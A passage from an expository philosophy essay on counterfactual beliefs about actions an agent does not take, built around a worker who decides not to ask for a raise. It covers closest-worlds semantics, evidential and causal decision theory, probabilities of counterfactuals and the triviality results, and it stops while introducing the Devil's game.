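# Counterfactual beliefs about actions not taken

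## Beliefs about actions an agent does not take

A counterfactual is a conditional of the form "if A were so, C would be so" or, about the past, "if A had been so, C would have been so". People hold many such beliefs about their own actions, including ones they have ruled out. A commuter who takes the train thinks that driving would have taken longer, and a patient who declines an operation thinks that it would not have helped. Philosophers have mostly asked what these conditionals mean and when they are true. Decision theorists and game theorists use them to say what makes a choice rational, and psychologists have studied their role in planning and hindsight. What difference can such a belief make to someone who is sure that the "if" clause is false?

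Take Maya, who has decided not to ask her manager for a raise. She believes that he would refuse if she asked.

Maya can suppose that she asks and he refuses, and infer that she would be embarrassed to meet him the next morning. When she stops supposing this, she has no reason to avoid him in the corridor, because nobody has refused her anything. Logicians call this step discharging the supposition, meaning that the reasoner drops it and no longer asserts what depended on it.

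Maya believes the whole conditional, that her manager would refuse her a raise if she asked, without supposing that she asks. She does not believe that he has refused her. Her belief is about what he is like this afternoon, or about his budget, and she can use it as she uses her other opinions. She may conclude that her pay will stay the same for as long as she keeps this job, and start looking for another, even though she never asks and he never refuses.

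Nolan (2022), in *Conditionals, Supposition, and Euthyphro*, examines a procedure that involves both attitudes. The philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed it as people's main way of assessing conditionals. On his account, people suppose the if-part, develop its consequences by imagination, background knowledge and deduction, and see whether they accept the then-part on that supposition. If they do, they accept the whole conditional "unconditionally, from outside the supposition". Nolan suspects the reverse, that people's judgements about conditionals guide what they take to follow from a supposition. On either account, Maya accepts the refusal only within the supposition, and accepts the conditional outright.

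Whether Maya forms a belief depends on how the refusal got into her supposition. In Nolan's example, someone who supposes that London Zoo acquires a woolly mammoth can go on to suppose that it acquires a velociraptor too. The second supposition does not follow from the first, and few people would accept that if the zoo acquires a mammoth, it acquires a velociraptor. Maya could likewise add the refusal to her daydream by stipulation, but she would gain no belief from doing so. She gains one if she supposes only that she asks, and then judges from what she knows of her manager that he would refuse.

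### Antecedents, credences and the Oswald pair

The if-part of a conditional is its antecedent and the then-part is its consequent. Maya believes the antecedent of her conditional is false, but the name "counterfactual" is a little misleading, because a counterfactual can have a true antecedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of Jones, who would show just the symptoms he now shows if he had taken arsenic. A doctor might offer that conditional as evidence that Jones did take arsenic.

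Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 (certainty that something is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). Maya might be certain that she will not ask, or might leave a small credence that she will. The conditional probability of C given A is the credence that C deserves once attention narrows to the cases in which A holds:

P(C | A) = P(A and C) / P(A)

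Suppose a bag holds ten balls, of which four are red, and three of the red ones have spots. The probability of drawing a red ball with spots is 0.3, and the probability of drawing a red ball is 0.4, so the probability of spots given red is 0.3 divided by 0.4, or 0.75. This kind of ratio is undefined when the condition has probability zero, so an agent who is completely certain that she will not take an action cannot use it to calculate how likely an outcome is given that action.

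Counterfactuals differ from indicative conditionals, which concern what is actually the case. The standard example is a pair of sentences that the philosopher Ernest Adams published in 1970. The indicative is "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did". Changing the tense and mood gives the counterfactual "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have".

Everybody knows that someone killed Kennedy, so we can accept the indicative "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did." The counterfactual "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" depends on whether anybody else was ready to do it in November 1963, and a person who thinks Oswald acted alone will reject it. In *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, Elstein and Williams (2014) attribute the difference to which premises the reasoner may use. The reasoner can use the fact that someone shot Kennedy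 when assessing the indicative, but that fact is somehow excluded when assessing the counterfactual.

The counterfactual is also the more natural grammatical form once an agent has ruled an action out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that after "Bob never danced", it sounds odd to add "if Bob danced, Leland danced", but fine to add "if Bob had danced, Leland would have danced". Maya has settled that she will not ask, so she naturally expresses her belief as a counterfactual, which is compatible with her not asking.

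### Closest worlds

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the account of counterfactuals that philosophers use most. It relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. "If A were so, C would be so" is true when C holds in the worlds most like the actual one in which A holds. (Stalnaker assumes there is a single closest world, while Lewis allows several to be equally close.) Maya's belief is therefore true if her manager refuses in all the worlds where she asks and which otherwise differ as little as possible from ours. In those worlds, he has the same temper and the same budget. Worlds in which he has just come into a fortune and wants to share it do not count, because they are less like ours.

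Adding detail to an antecedent can turn a true counterfactual into a false one. For example, it can be true that an Olympic athlete would win a race but false that an Olympic athlete with a broken leg would win it. Similarly, Maya can believe that her manager would refuse if she asked, and also that he would agree if she asked with a rival offer, because the closest worlds in which she has a rival offer are not the closest worlds in which she simply asks. Together, these beliefs give her a better reason to look for another job than the first belief alone.

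Closeness is hard to define. The philosopher Kit Fine objected in 1975 that overall resemblance gives the wrong answers. If President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would plausibly have been a war, yet a world in which a short circuit stops the missiles is far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied by ranking the criteria for closeness. Avoiding large violations of natural law matters most, followed by matching actual history exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and then by avoiding small violations. Approximate resemblance in particular facts counts for little or nothing.

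The ranking handles the Nixon example, but it has trouble with a case much closer to Maya's, in which you decline to bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. Most people would say that you would have won if you had bet, which holds the result of the toss fixed even though it came after your decision. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such examples. Working out what an unchosen option would have led to requires deciding which later facts to hold fixed, and the closest-world account does not supply a rule for that.

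Edgington (2008) takes a more radical position in *Counterfactuals*, denying that a counterfactual expresses a proposition, true or false. On her view, a conditional belief is a degree of confidence in the consequent under the supposition of the antecedent, measured by conditional probability, rather than a belief that something is the case. If she is right, one cannot simply add "he would refuse if I asked" to the list of things Maya believes to be true.

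The two views differ less in practice than they seem to. Edgington holds that a judgement about what would have happened typically expresses a view about how likely it was at an earlier time, and that this view can be right or wrong. She also thinks such judgements matter chiefly because people need them to work out what is actually the case. For example, a visitor who sees a dark house infers that the family is out, because the lights would be on if they were at home. So even without a proposition for Maya to believe, her confidence that he would refuse is still connected to her other beliefs about the actual world.

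### Why a choice leaves such beliefs behind

To choose between options, an agent needs some view of what would happen if she took each one. After she chooses, she keeps her views about the others, which are now beliefs about actions she does not take. When Maya was deciding whether to ask or keep quiet, she needed an opinion about how her manager would respond if she asked, and she still has that opinion after keeping quiet.

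"Making a decision means choosing among alternatives," the game theorist Robert Aumann wrote in 1995, and one must therefore consider what would happen if one did something other than what one actually does (quoted in Bonanno, *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*). Stalnaker (1996), in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, adds that an agent has to reason about some situations she knows will never come about. According to Skyrms, in *Bayesian subjunctive conditionals for games and decisions*, decision theory handles counterfactuals so smoothly that decision theorists hardly discuss them except where they cause problems. But causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would bring about, was first stated in terms of counterfactuals and barely mentioned causation, as Gallow notes in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*.

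An outsider also needs to know these beliefs to judge the choice. In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bonanno calls a choice rational if, according to the agent's own beliefs, no other feasible action would lead to an outcome she prefers. An outsider with a complete record of what Maya does and earns still could not tell whether her silence was rational in this sense without knowing what she thinks would have happened if she had asked. Her choice can be rational even if that belief is false. Similarly, a person who wants hot water acts rationally when she turns on the tap marked "hot", even if someone has secretly swapped the labels.

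Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, argues that deliberation does not require counterfactuals, because material conditionals are enough while the options are still open. The material conditional "if A, C" means only "either not A or C", so it is true whenever A is false. In his example, Bob wants a hot shower in an Italian hotel. The right tap is marked "c", which Bob takes to stand for "cold" (it stands for *caldo*, "hot"), and the left tap is unmarked. Before he chooses, Bob thinks he might turn on either tap, and in every case he considers possible where he turns on the right one, cold water comes out. The material conditional "either I don't turn on the right tap or I get cold water" adequately expresses that belief.

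Then he decides on the left tap. He now rules out turning on the right one, so the material conditional no longer captures what he thinks would happen if he did. Because Bob believes he won't turn on the right tap, he believes "either I don't turn on the right tap or I get cold water", but he also believes "either I don't turn on the right tap or I get hot water". His opinion about the right tap has to take another form. Bonanno proposes that it restates what he believed before choosing, with only the tense and mood changed. While deciding, Bob thinks "if I turn on the right tap I will get cold water". With his hand on the left tap he thinks "if I were to turn on the right tap I would get cold water", and afterwards, provided that nothing has surprised him, "if I had turned on the right tap I would have got cold water".

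Bonanno's argument therefore narrows Aumann's claim without removing the need for counterfactuals. An agent may be able to deliberate without them, but on Bonanno's account she needs them to state her view of an option she has ruled out. The restatement rule suits an agent who has learned nothing since she chose. When cold water comes out of the left tap, Bob will probably change his mind about the right one, unless he concludes that the hotel has run out of hot water. If Maya hears next week that her department has money again, she should reconsider what would happen if she asked.

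### How the belief can affect conduct

These beliefs most directly affect the choice itself. Maya doesn't ask because she expects her manager to refuse, and if she came to think her manager would agree, she would have a reason to reconsider. People readily cite such beliefs to explain what they do. In an example from Elstein and Williams, Sian runs at a building and jumps because she thinks that if she tried to leap over it, she would clear it and impress her friends. Unlike Sian's belief, Maya's belief about asking also helps explain a different action, her job search.

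The job search depends on what else she infers about the actual world. If her manager would refuse, some fact about him or his budget explains why, and that fact may also affect whether he will pay for her training course. It is a separate question whether this reasoning improves her predictions, given that she never tests the belief by asking.

Maya can still learn something about the option she passed up. If a colleague in the same position asks and gets the money, she has some evidence of what asking would have paid her, and may act differently next year. Looking back also affects how people plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by the psychologist Ruth Byrne in which people who used certain counterfactual thoughts about an event to form plans did better in related situations later. People who dwelt on how things could have been worse were less persistent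 and did not improve.

Other people also hold beliefs about actions an agent does not take. A manager may keep wages low because he is sure Maya would not resign over it, and as long as he gives her no cause to resign, he will not find out whether he is right. If he was certain she would never ask for a raise and she did, he would have to revise his opinion of her, and what she expects him to conclude could affect whether she asks. Game theorists disagree about how to treat such unexpected moves. Aumann and Stalnaker reached opposite conclusions about what follows from common knowledge of rationality, and Halpern traces the difference to how each interprets a counterfactual about a point in the game that the players may never reach.

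Beliefs about what someone would do also affect judgements of their character. Maya may come to think her manager is mean, and treat him accordingly, because she believes he would refuse a request he has never received.

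## Two ways of supposing an action, and how likely a counterfactual is

Maya may think it likely, but not certain, that her manager would refuse. Whether she should ask depends partly on how likely she thinks a refusal is. To estimate this probability, she has to suppose that she asks, and there are two ways of supposing it that can give different probabilities.

Elstein and Williams illustrate the two ways of supposing an action with President Nixon, alone in his office in the 1970s. If we suppose that he had pressed the nuclear button, the Russians retaliate, other countries join in, and the result is devastation. If we suppose that he did in fact press it, we conclude that the failsafes must have worked and Nixon must have called off the attack in time, because we know there was no nuclear war. In both cases we suppose that Nixon pressed the button, but only the first supposition leads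 to a war.

When we conclude that the failsafes worked, we are supposing as actual that Nixon pressed the button. We add this as new evidence to everything else we know, including the fact that there was no war. When we conclude that there would have been a war, we are supposing as counterfactual that he pressed it. We ask what would have happened if he had pressed the button and the facts that don't depend on his pressing it had stayed the same. Whether there was a war depends on whether he pressed it, so we can't use the fact that there was none.

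What follows from supposing something as actual therefore depends on the evidence we have. Much of our evidence that someone shot Kennedy has nothing to do with Oswald, so we can keep that evidence when we suppose that Oswald did not shoot him. Elstein and Williams contrast this with the shooting of the Romanovs. If our only evidence that anyone shot them were evidence that the Bolsheviks did, and we learned that the Bolsheviks did not, we might well conclude that nobody did.

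### Two expected values

Decision theorists score an act by its expected value. They take each state the world might be in, multiply the value of the act's outcome in that state by the probability of the state on the supposition that the agent performs the act, and add up the results. Since an agent can suppose in two ways that she performs it, the act has two scores:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

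U(A) = Σ P(S // A) × u(A and S)

The sign Σ means "add up over all the states S", and u(A and S) is the value of doing A in state S. P(S | A) is the probability of S when one supposes A as actual, normally the conditional probability. Schwarz (2018), in *Subjunctive conditional probability*, writes P(S // A) for the probability of S when one supposes A as counterfactual. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by V, and causal decision theory ranks them by U. Elstein and Williams, following the philosopher James Joyce, treat this as the only difference between the theories.

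The two scores rank the actions differently in Newcomb's problem. A predictor who seems never to be wrong about you has prepared two boxes. A transparent box holds £100. A closed box holds £1,000 if she predicted that you would open only that one, and nothing if she predicted that you would open both. If you suppose as actual that you open both, the closed box is almost certainly empty, so V is about £100, compared with about £1,000 for opening the closed box alone. If you suppose as counterfactual that you open both, the contents stay as they are, and you get £100 more than you would from the closed box alone, whatever it holds.

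### What Maya should expect if she asks

Maya's case has the same structure, but without the predictor. She thinks her manager may undervalue her, or there may be a budget freeze, or neither may be true. For simplicity, she rules out both being true. How likely a refusal is depends on which possibility is true.

| Possibility | Credence now | Credence given that she asks | Chance of refusal if she asks |
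|---|---|---|---|
| He undervalues her | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Budget freeze | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.2 |

If Maya supposes as counterfactual that she asks, she keeps her present credences, because asking would not change her manager's opinion of her or end a budget freeze. The probability that he refuses is then

(0.2 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.58

But Maya also knows that she is cautious, and that she would ask only after hearing good news about the department's finances. If she supposes as actual that she asks, she should infer that she has heard some, which makes a freeze unlikely. The credences in the third column replace her present ones, and the probability of refusal drops:

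(0.2 × 0.9) + (0.05 × 1) + (0.75 × 0.2) = 0.38

The difference is large enough to reverse her decision. If a raise is worth 10 to her, a refusal −10, and keeping quiet 0, then U(ask) is (0.42 × 10) − (0.58 × 10), or −1.6, so causal decision theory favours keeping quiet. V(ask) is (0.62 × 10) − (0.38 × 10), or 2.4, so evidential decision theory favours asking.

Each probability is correct for a different question. A colleague who shares Maya's opinions and hears that she has asked should put the probability of a refusal at 0.38. For Maya, who is deciding whether to ask, 0.58 seems the better guide, since asking does not improve the department's finances. The two probabilities are equal if she already knows, when she decides, that she has heard no news. Asking would then be out of character, and she would learn nothing about the budget by supposing that she asks.

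### Choosing a moment to suppose from

Supposing an action counterfactually requires holding some facts fixed, and Elstein and Williams show that how likely the counterfactual is can depend on the time from which we hold them fixed. Guards are holding a boy called Rhodri in a tower and watching him closely, so an escape attempt today would very likely fail. He could have drugged them last night, but he did not. Yesterday evening, the most likely way for him to try to escape today was to drug the guards first and then climb down the drainpipe. So the chance that he succeeds given that he tries was high as of yesterday and is low as of today.

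Backtracking is reasoning from a supposed event to the earlier events that would have led to it. Maya backtracks if she thinks, "If I asked, it would be because I had heard good news, so he would probably agree." This moves her probability back towards 0.38, even though she is supposing the action as counterfactual. Elstein and Williams don't object to backtracking in general, and think it is useful for some inferences about what actually happened. For a decision, they say, the right moment is just before the agent acts, because she can affect only what comes later.

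In Newcomb's problem, this choice of moment determines whether an agent opens one box or both. Before the predictor makes her prediction, the chance that the closed box will be empty is high given that the agent opens both boxes and low given that she opens only the closed one. An agent who supposed from that earlier moment would open only the closed box, even if she ranked her acts by U. Causal decision theory therefore favours opening both boxes only if it includes a rule about which moment to suppose from.

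### Three accounts of the right credence

Maya reached 0.58 by averaging chances, but philosophers disagree about whether that is the right way to assess a counterfactual. A simpler proposal is that her credence in "he would refuse if I asked" should be her credence that this sentence is true, as with any other sentence. Allan Gibbard and William Harper formulated causal decision theory on this basis in 1978.

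How likely the counterfactual is depends on what it takes for it to be true. On Lewis's account, the manager must refuse in all the closest worlds where Maya asks. If he undervalues her, the chance of refusal is 0.9, so he presumably agrees in a few of those worlds, and the counterfactual is false. It is true only if there is a budget freeze. Maya's credence in the counterfactual should then be 0.3, which seems too low for someone who thinks a refusal is more likely than not.

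Stalnaker's account has a single closest world, but facts about the actual world usually don't determine which of many candidates it is. He counts a counterfactual as true if its consequent holds in every candidate, false if it holds in none, and indeterminate otherwise. Maya would then have credence 0.3 that her counterfactual is true and 0.7 that it is indeterminate. As Edgington complains, there is no well-developed theory of how confident to be in a conditional that is almost certainly indeterminate.

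Lewis described another method, imaging, in 1976. Maya starts with all the worlds she considers possible, each with its share of probability. She moves the share of each world in which she keeps quiet to the closest world in which she asks, then adds up the shares of the worlds in which he refuses. Ordinary conditional probability instead discards the worlds in which she keeps quiet and scales up the shares of the rest in proportion. According to Eva and Hartmann's *The Logic of Partial Supposition*, conditional probability is the most popular formal model of supposing something as actual, and imaging is the most popular formal model of supposing it as counterfactual.

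In its simple form, imaging sends a world's whole share to one other world. This implies that someone who knew everything about the actual world would also know what would have happened if Maya had asked, which is hard to believe if the outcome depended on chance. In 1982, Peter Gärdenfors proposed a more general version that can split a world's share among several worlds. Of the 0.2 that Maya gives to being undervalued, 0.18 goes to worlds where he refuses and 0.02 to worlds where he agrees. The 0.3 for a budget freeze all goes to refusal, and the 0.5 for neither splits into 0.1 for refusal and 0.4 for agreement. The total for refusal is again 0.58.

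The account that Maya used in the first place is expected conditional chance, which Skyrms developed. It weights each possible value of the chance by the agent's credence that it is the true value:

P(C // A) = Σ x × P(the chance of C given A is x)

For example, Schultheis, in *Counterfactual Probability*, imagines a coin that nobody tossed. You think its chance of landing heads, if tossed, was equally likely to be 30% or 60%. It is natural to be 45% confident that it would have landed heads. Schwarz points out that Schultheis's account is a special case of general imaging, in which the chances determine how to split each world's share of probability. Bradley, in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals*, defends a similar account that replaces the chance with the conditional credence of an ideal expert who is as well informed as anyone could be at the time.

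Maya should weight the chances by what she believes now. Simply recalling how confident she was before she made up her mind would be a mistake, as an example from Ernest Adams shows. Leitgeb (2012) uses it in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A* to defend Skyrms's formula. A metal box has two buttons, a and b, and a light that comes on if someone has pushed exactly one of them. There is one chance in a thousand that someone pushed a and one in a million that someone pushed b. Before the light comes on, you should be 99.9% confident that if someone pushed b, it will. Then it comes on. Almost certainly someone pushed a, so if someone had pushed b, the light would have stayed off. The expected chance gives this answer, unlike your earlier confidence, because most of your credence now goes to worlds where someone pushed a.

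Expected chance has trouble when an agent knows how a chancy process turned out. In Schwarz's example, a cat spends the night in one of two laboratory rooms. The chance of a fatal dose of radiation is 0.99 in room 1 and 0.98 in room 2, and in the morning the cat walks out unharmed. The chance that it would have survived if it had stayed in room 2 was 0.02. But the cat may well have been in room 2, and if it was, it survived there. If both rooms were equally likely at first, its survival makes room 2 twice as likely as room 1. Schwarz concludes that the right credence that the cat would have survived in room 2 is much higher than 0.02.

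In a similar case from Edgington, her car breaks down on the way to the airport, and she tells the mechanic that if she had caught her plane she would be halfway to Paris. He has just heard on the radio that the plane crashed, and replies that she would be dead. He seems to be right, even though the crash was extremely unlikely when she missed the flight. Edgington therefore amends the account. The relevant chance is still the chance at a time when the antecedent could have come true, but it must also take into account later facts that affect the consequent and that the antecedent would not have influenced. If the company had announced an unexpected freeze an hour after Maya decided not to ask, and her manager would not have replied before then, she should take the freeze into account when judging what would have happened if she had asked.

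### When the agent is certain she will not act

If Maya becomes completely certain that she will not ask, P(refuse | ask) is undefined, so V(ask) is undefined too. Evidential decision theory then cannot compare asking with keeping quiet unless it adds another definition of conditional probability. Maya can still suppose counterfactually that she asks, and each of the three accounts can give a probability that she would be refused.

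If Maya's credence in the counterfactual is her credence that it is true, her certainty that she stays silent causes no problem. The counterfactual is about what he would do if she asked, so it can have any probability even when "Maya asks" has probability zero. On Lewis's truth conditions, her credence is still 0.3. Elstein and Williams object that an agent who relies on such credences can end up ignoring a real risk of disaster, and they support this with a gamble they call the Devil's game.

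Imaging also works, because it starts from the worlds in which Maya keeps quiet, and these now have all the probability. But it needs a rule for moving that probability, and she cannot get the rule from her own credences conditional on asking, because she no longer has any. One popular version of causal decision theory has the same problem. It takes the agent's own probability of refusal given that she asks and there is a freeze, does the same for each other possibility, and averages the results. As Schwarz notes, these conditional probabilities may also be undefined. Maya has to get her 0.9, 1 and 0.2 from somewhere else, such as her manager's record with other people.

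Expected chance still gives 0.58, as before, if there was some chance that she would ask. A credence of zero does not imply a chance of zero, since Maya can be sure of her decision and still think that it might have gone the other way. But if the world is deterministic, the past and the laws of nature already ruled out every action that people did not take. Her asking would then have had no chance, and the chance of refusal given that she asks would also be undefined. Schultheis mentions two remedies. One is to use Popper functions, which treat conditional probability as basic and so allow it even when the condition has probability zero. The other is to use hypothetical probabilities that give the antecedent a positive value and are suitably related to the agent's own.

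### The triviality results

People who give 0.58 as the probability that he would refuse if she asked seem to be giving the probability of a conditional. A series of proofs known as triviality results suggests that we cannot, in general, treat a conditional as stating a proposition, something true or false, and treat a number like 0.58 as the probability that it is true.

In 1976 Lewis published the original result against the idea that one's credence in an indicative conditional, "if A, then C", always equals the conditional probability of C given A. Suppose you draw a card from a full pack. Let A be "it is red" and C be "it is a diamond", and write A → C for the proposition that if it is red, it is a diamond. Half of the red cards are diamonds, so your credence in A → C should be 1/2. Lewis argued as follows.

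1. By the ordinary rules of probability, P(A → C) = P(A → C | C) × P(C) + P(A → C | not C) × P(not C).
2. Suppose you learn that the card is a diamond. The probability that it is a diamond given that it is red is now 1. If credence in the conditional always equals the conditional probability, then P(A → C | C) = 1.
3. Suppose you learn instead that it is not a diamond. By the same reasoning, P(A → C | not C) = 0.
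4. Therefore P(A → C) = (1 × 1/4) + (0 × 3/4) = 1/4.

But your credence was supposed to be 1/2. For any A that might be true with or without C, the same steps imply that the probability of C given A equals the probability of C. If that were so, learning that a card was red could never make it more likely to be a diamond. Most philosophers have concluded that no single proposition has the right probability for every rational person in every state of information.

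Robert Williams, Elstein's co-author, argued in 2012 that the same problem affects counterfactuals. His argument concerns an agent who knows the chances and nothing else relevant. If expected chance is correct, her credence in the counterfactual equals the chance of C given A. If the counterfactual is a proposition, it also has a chance of its own, and her credence should equal that too. The chance of the counterfactual must then equal the chance of C given A. Lewis refuted the same equation for credences, and Williams applies Lewis's reasoning to chances.

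Schwarz replies that the problem lies in the proof's assumptions about chance, before counterfactuals are introduced. The proof assumes that an agent should match her credences to the chances she knows about, and that chances change over time as credences do when someone learns something. The matching rule implies that the true chances at any time give probability 1 to the hypothesis that they are the true chances. Learning never removes a probability of 1, so if chances changed in the same way, later chances would still give probability 1 to the hypothesis that the earlier ones were correct. Wu (2022), in *Counterfactual Triviality and Structural Causal Models*, argues instead that two of Williams's four premises concern different types of counterfactual. Wu's argument uses models in which equations represent how some variables depend on others.

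Schultheis reaches a similar result with fewer assumptions about chance. Suppose that credence in a counterfactual always equals the expected chance. Then anyone certain that the manager would refuse must be certain that refusal has chance 1, and anyone certain that this counterfactual is false must be certain that refusal does not have chance 1. If this holds for Maya whether she learns that the counterfactual is true or that it is false, her current credence in it must equal her credence that refusal has chance 1. That credence is 0.3, her credence in a budget freeze, but the expected chance is 0.58, which contradicts the supposition.

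Santorio's *General Triviality for Counterfactuals* makes no assumption about chance. The problem is easiest to see if one accepts, as Lewis did, that "he might refuse if I asked" means "it is false that he would not refuse if I asked". Maya's credences that he would refuse and that he would not should add up to 1, because they are her credences in the two outcomes on a single supposition. Her credence that he would refuse is then 1 minus her credence that he would not, which is also her credence that he might. But there is some chance that he would refuse in all three cases, so she should be certain that he might, while she is only 0.58 confident that he would. Santorio then derives the same conclusion from weaker principles, without Lewis's definition of "might". One of these principles is that someone certain that he might refuse should not have zero credence that he would.

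### What a person believes when she believes a counterfactual

Perhaps, then, no proposition has a probability of 0.58. If so, what does Maya believe when she is fairly confident that her manager would refuse if she asked?

Edgington, who denies that counterfactuals express propositions, answers that Maya is confident of a refusal only on the supposition that she asks. Edgington compares conditional beliefs to statements with "most". In the bag of ten balls, four are red and three of the red ones have spots, so most of the red balls have spots. This can't be restated as a claim about most of the balls in the bag. For instance, most of the balls are either not red or spotted, since nine of the ten are, but that would still be true if none of the red balls had spots, since six of the ten are not red. No other restatement works either, because "most of the red balls" is only about the red balls.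 In the same way, Maya's 0.58 concerns only the possibilities in which she asks.

Edgington supports this with an example of an ordinary uncertain judgement. A doctor is about 90% sure that Fred will be cured if he has an operation. Fred declines it. The doctor learns nothing else new, and says it is very likely that he would have been cured if he had had it. On Lewis's truth conditions, she should now be certain that the counterfactual is false, because the operation fails in some of the closest worlds where Fred has it. It would be strange for her confidence to fall from 90% to zero just because Fred declined.

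One could reply that the doctor simply believes that if Fred had had the operation, there would have been a 90% chance of a cure. Edgington answers that the doctor may not believe this. She may think the operation could have gone in several ways, some with a very low chance of success, and 90% may be her overall estimate.

Leitgeb keeps truth conditions but makes them less strict. He holds that a counterfactual is true when the chance of the consequent given the antecedent is very high, so it can be true despite a few exceptions. A person then has two attitudes to it. She finds it acceptable to a degree equal to the expected chance, and she believes it is true to a degree equal to her credence that the chance is very high. If 0.85 counts as very high, the counterfactual about Maya's manager is true if he undervalues her, and also if there is a freeze. She should find it acceptable to degree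 0.58 and believe to degree 0.5 that it is true.

Edgington rejects truth conditions of this type. If a 99% chance were enough for truth, someone who knew the chance was 99% should be certain of the counterfactual, but she would be only 99% sure. Combining counterfactuals also creates a problem. If you had drawn one of a hundred numbered balls, it would very probably not have been number 1, and the same goes for every other number. All hundred counterfactuals would be true, although together they imply that you would have drawn a ball with no number. One way to avoid this is to require a chance of 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alan Hájek does so and accepts that most ordinary counterfactuals are false.

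Leitgeb has his own objections to Edgington's view. People deny counterfactuals and put them inside other sentences, which is easy to explain if counterfactuals are propositions. Suppose a match has a 50% chance of lighting if struck. We can confidently deny that it would be very likely to light, without accepting that it would be very likely not to. But if the original judgement is only a degree of confidence under a supposition, it is unclear what we are denying. It is also hard to see what Maya would be supposing if she said, "If it were true that he would refuse if I asked, I would look for another job." These are real problems for Edgington, who acknowledges that giving up truth means giving up a ready-made theory of conditionals inside other conditionals.

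Schultheis keeps both truth and the link with chance by making the proposition a counterfactual expresses depend on context, specifically on which of her knowledge the speaker holds fixed. This can change when she learns something. The triviality proofs compare Maya's credence before and after learning, and assume that "he would refuse if I asked" expresses the same proposition both times. If it does not, the proofs fail. Santorio doubts that this approach can work for counterfactuals, because he thinks people do not usually interpret them relative to what someone knows. Schultheis thinks they do, and this is their main disagreement.

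A more drastic response is to suppose that there is always a definite fact about what would have happened. Schwarz argues that there is then no formal obstacle to treating 0.58 as the probability of a proposition. But this requires a fact about how a coin that nobody tossed would have landed, in addition to every fact about its shape, its surroundings and the laws of nature. Schwarz finds such facts puzzling, because if they are independent of the chances, it is unclear why knowing that a coin is fair should oblige anyone to have credence 1/2 that it would have landed heads.

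He also thinks the evidence for linking counterfactuals to these numbers is weaker than it looks. On a theory that Lewis proposed and Angelika Kratzer developed, the "if" clause in "it is probable that if I asked, he would refuse" limits the possibilities to which "probable" applies. The speaker is giving a high probability to his refusal on the supposition that she asks, not giving a probability to a conditional. One can then accept that 0.58 is the right answer without looking for a proposition with that probability, and still hold that "he would refuse if I asked" is true or false when it stands alone.

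Elstein and Williams take a similar view of decisions. They treat counterfactual supposition as a distinct attitude that relates two propositions, rather than as a belief in a third. When Maya explains her silence by saying "he would refuse if I asked", she tells others how likely she thinks he would be to refuse if she asked. Her listeners can understand her even if the best theory of counterfactuals gives the sentence a different probability.

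This account of the case is plausible because Maya's decision doesn't require a separate proposition about what he would do. Her 0.58 comes from her credences about the budget and his opinion of her, and from the chance of refusal under each possibility. If she learns that there is no budget freeze, her other two credences rise in proportion, and the probability that he would refuse falls from 0.58 to 0.4, although she still doesn't intend to ask.

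## Choosing when one option has already been ruled out

Maya's decision to keep quiet did not affect her figures of 0.58 and 0.4, and it should not have. She decided not to ask because of what she thinks would happen if she did, so her decision cannot be a reason for thinking that it would happen. But on some ways of representing her opinion about what would happen, her certainty that she will keep quiet changes that opinion. A good option can then look bad, or a disastrous one safe, because she is sure she will not take it.

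### Conditionals that are true because nobody acts

The material conditional has this fault in its simplest form, as in Bob's beliefs about the right tap after he had decided on the left one. If Maya is certain that she won't ask, she must accept both "either I don't ask or he fires me" and "either I don't ask or he doubles my pay". Logicians call a conditional vacuously true when it is true only because its antecedent is false.

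These conditionals mislead us when we use them to judge whether a choice is rational. Bonanno's simplest test of rationality requires only that an agent believe the alternative leads to something she likes no better than what she gets. Suppose Maya is certain that she will keep quiet, so she accepts the material conditional "if I ask, I will be fired." She prefers her present pay to being fired, so her silence passes the test. It would pass even if she had noticed that her manager was eager to give her a raise, or if she had made up her mind for no reason at all.

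Bonanno's defence is to assume that an agent who is still deliberating thinks she might take any of the available actions. While Bob is deliberating in the shower, he considers two worlds possible. In one he turns on the left tap and gets hot water, and in the other he turns on the right tap and gets cold water.

Bob thinks he might turn on the right tap and not get hot water, so he does not believe "either I don't turn on the right tap or I get hot water". If he rules this possibility out before comparing the taps, he will also believe that statement and have no basis for choosing.

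Besides keeping every action possible, Bonanno requires the agent to consider the same circumstances possible whichever action she takes and, if she has credences about them, to give them the same credences. Otherwise, Bob might consider it possible that he uses the right tap, but only in worlds where the boiler has broken down. He would then expect cold water from the right tap for a reason that has nothing to do with the tap. The requirement also rules out thinking, in Newcomb's problem, that the closed box will be empty if you open both boxes and full if you open only one. It would also require Maya to give a budget freeze the same credence whether or not she asks, which leads to 0.58 rather than 0.38. So although Bonanno does without counterfactuals during deliberation, he holds the circumstances fixed much as someone who supposes an action counterfactually does.

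Bonanno accepts that, on his approach, an agent who does not yet know what she will choose cannot know that she will choose rationally. His approach also does not easily explain beliefs about options that were never open. He says that after choosing, Bob's counterfactual about the right tap restates what Bob believed while deliberating. But a lifelong vegetarian may be certain before she opens the menu that she will not order the steak, and still think that it would have cost her £30. She never deliberated with the steak as an open option, so her belief cannot restate one she held while doing so. Bonanno can reply that she was not deliberating about the steak, which seems right, but then her belief about its price needs another explanation.

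### The Devil's game

Elstein and Williams argue that, on one influential theory, counterfactuals also face this problem, even though a false antecedent alone does not make a counterfactual true. In their Devil's game, you can refuse to play, which is worth 0 to you. If you play, someone tosses a fair coin a fixed number of times. You go to hell if every toss lands heads, and otherwise you get a small treat worth 1.

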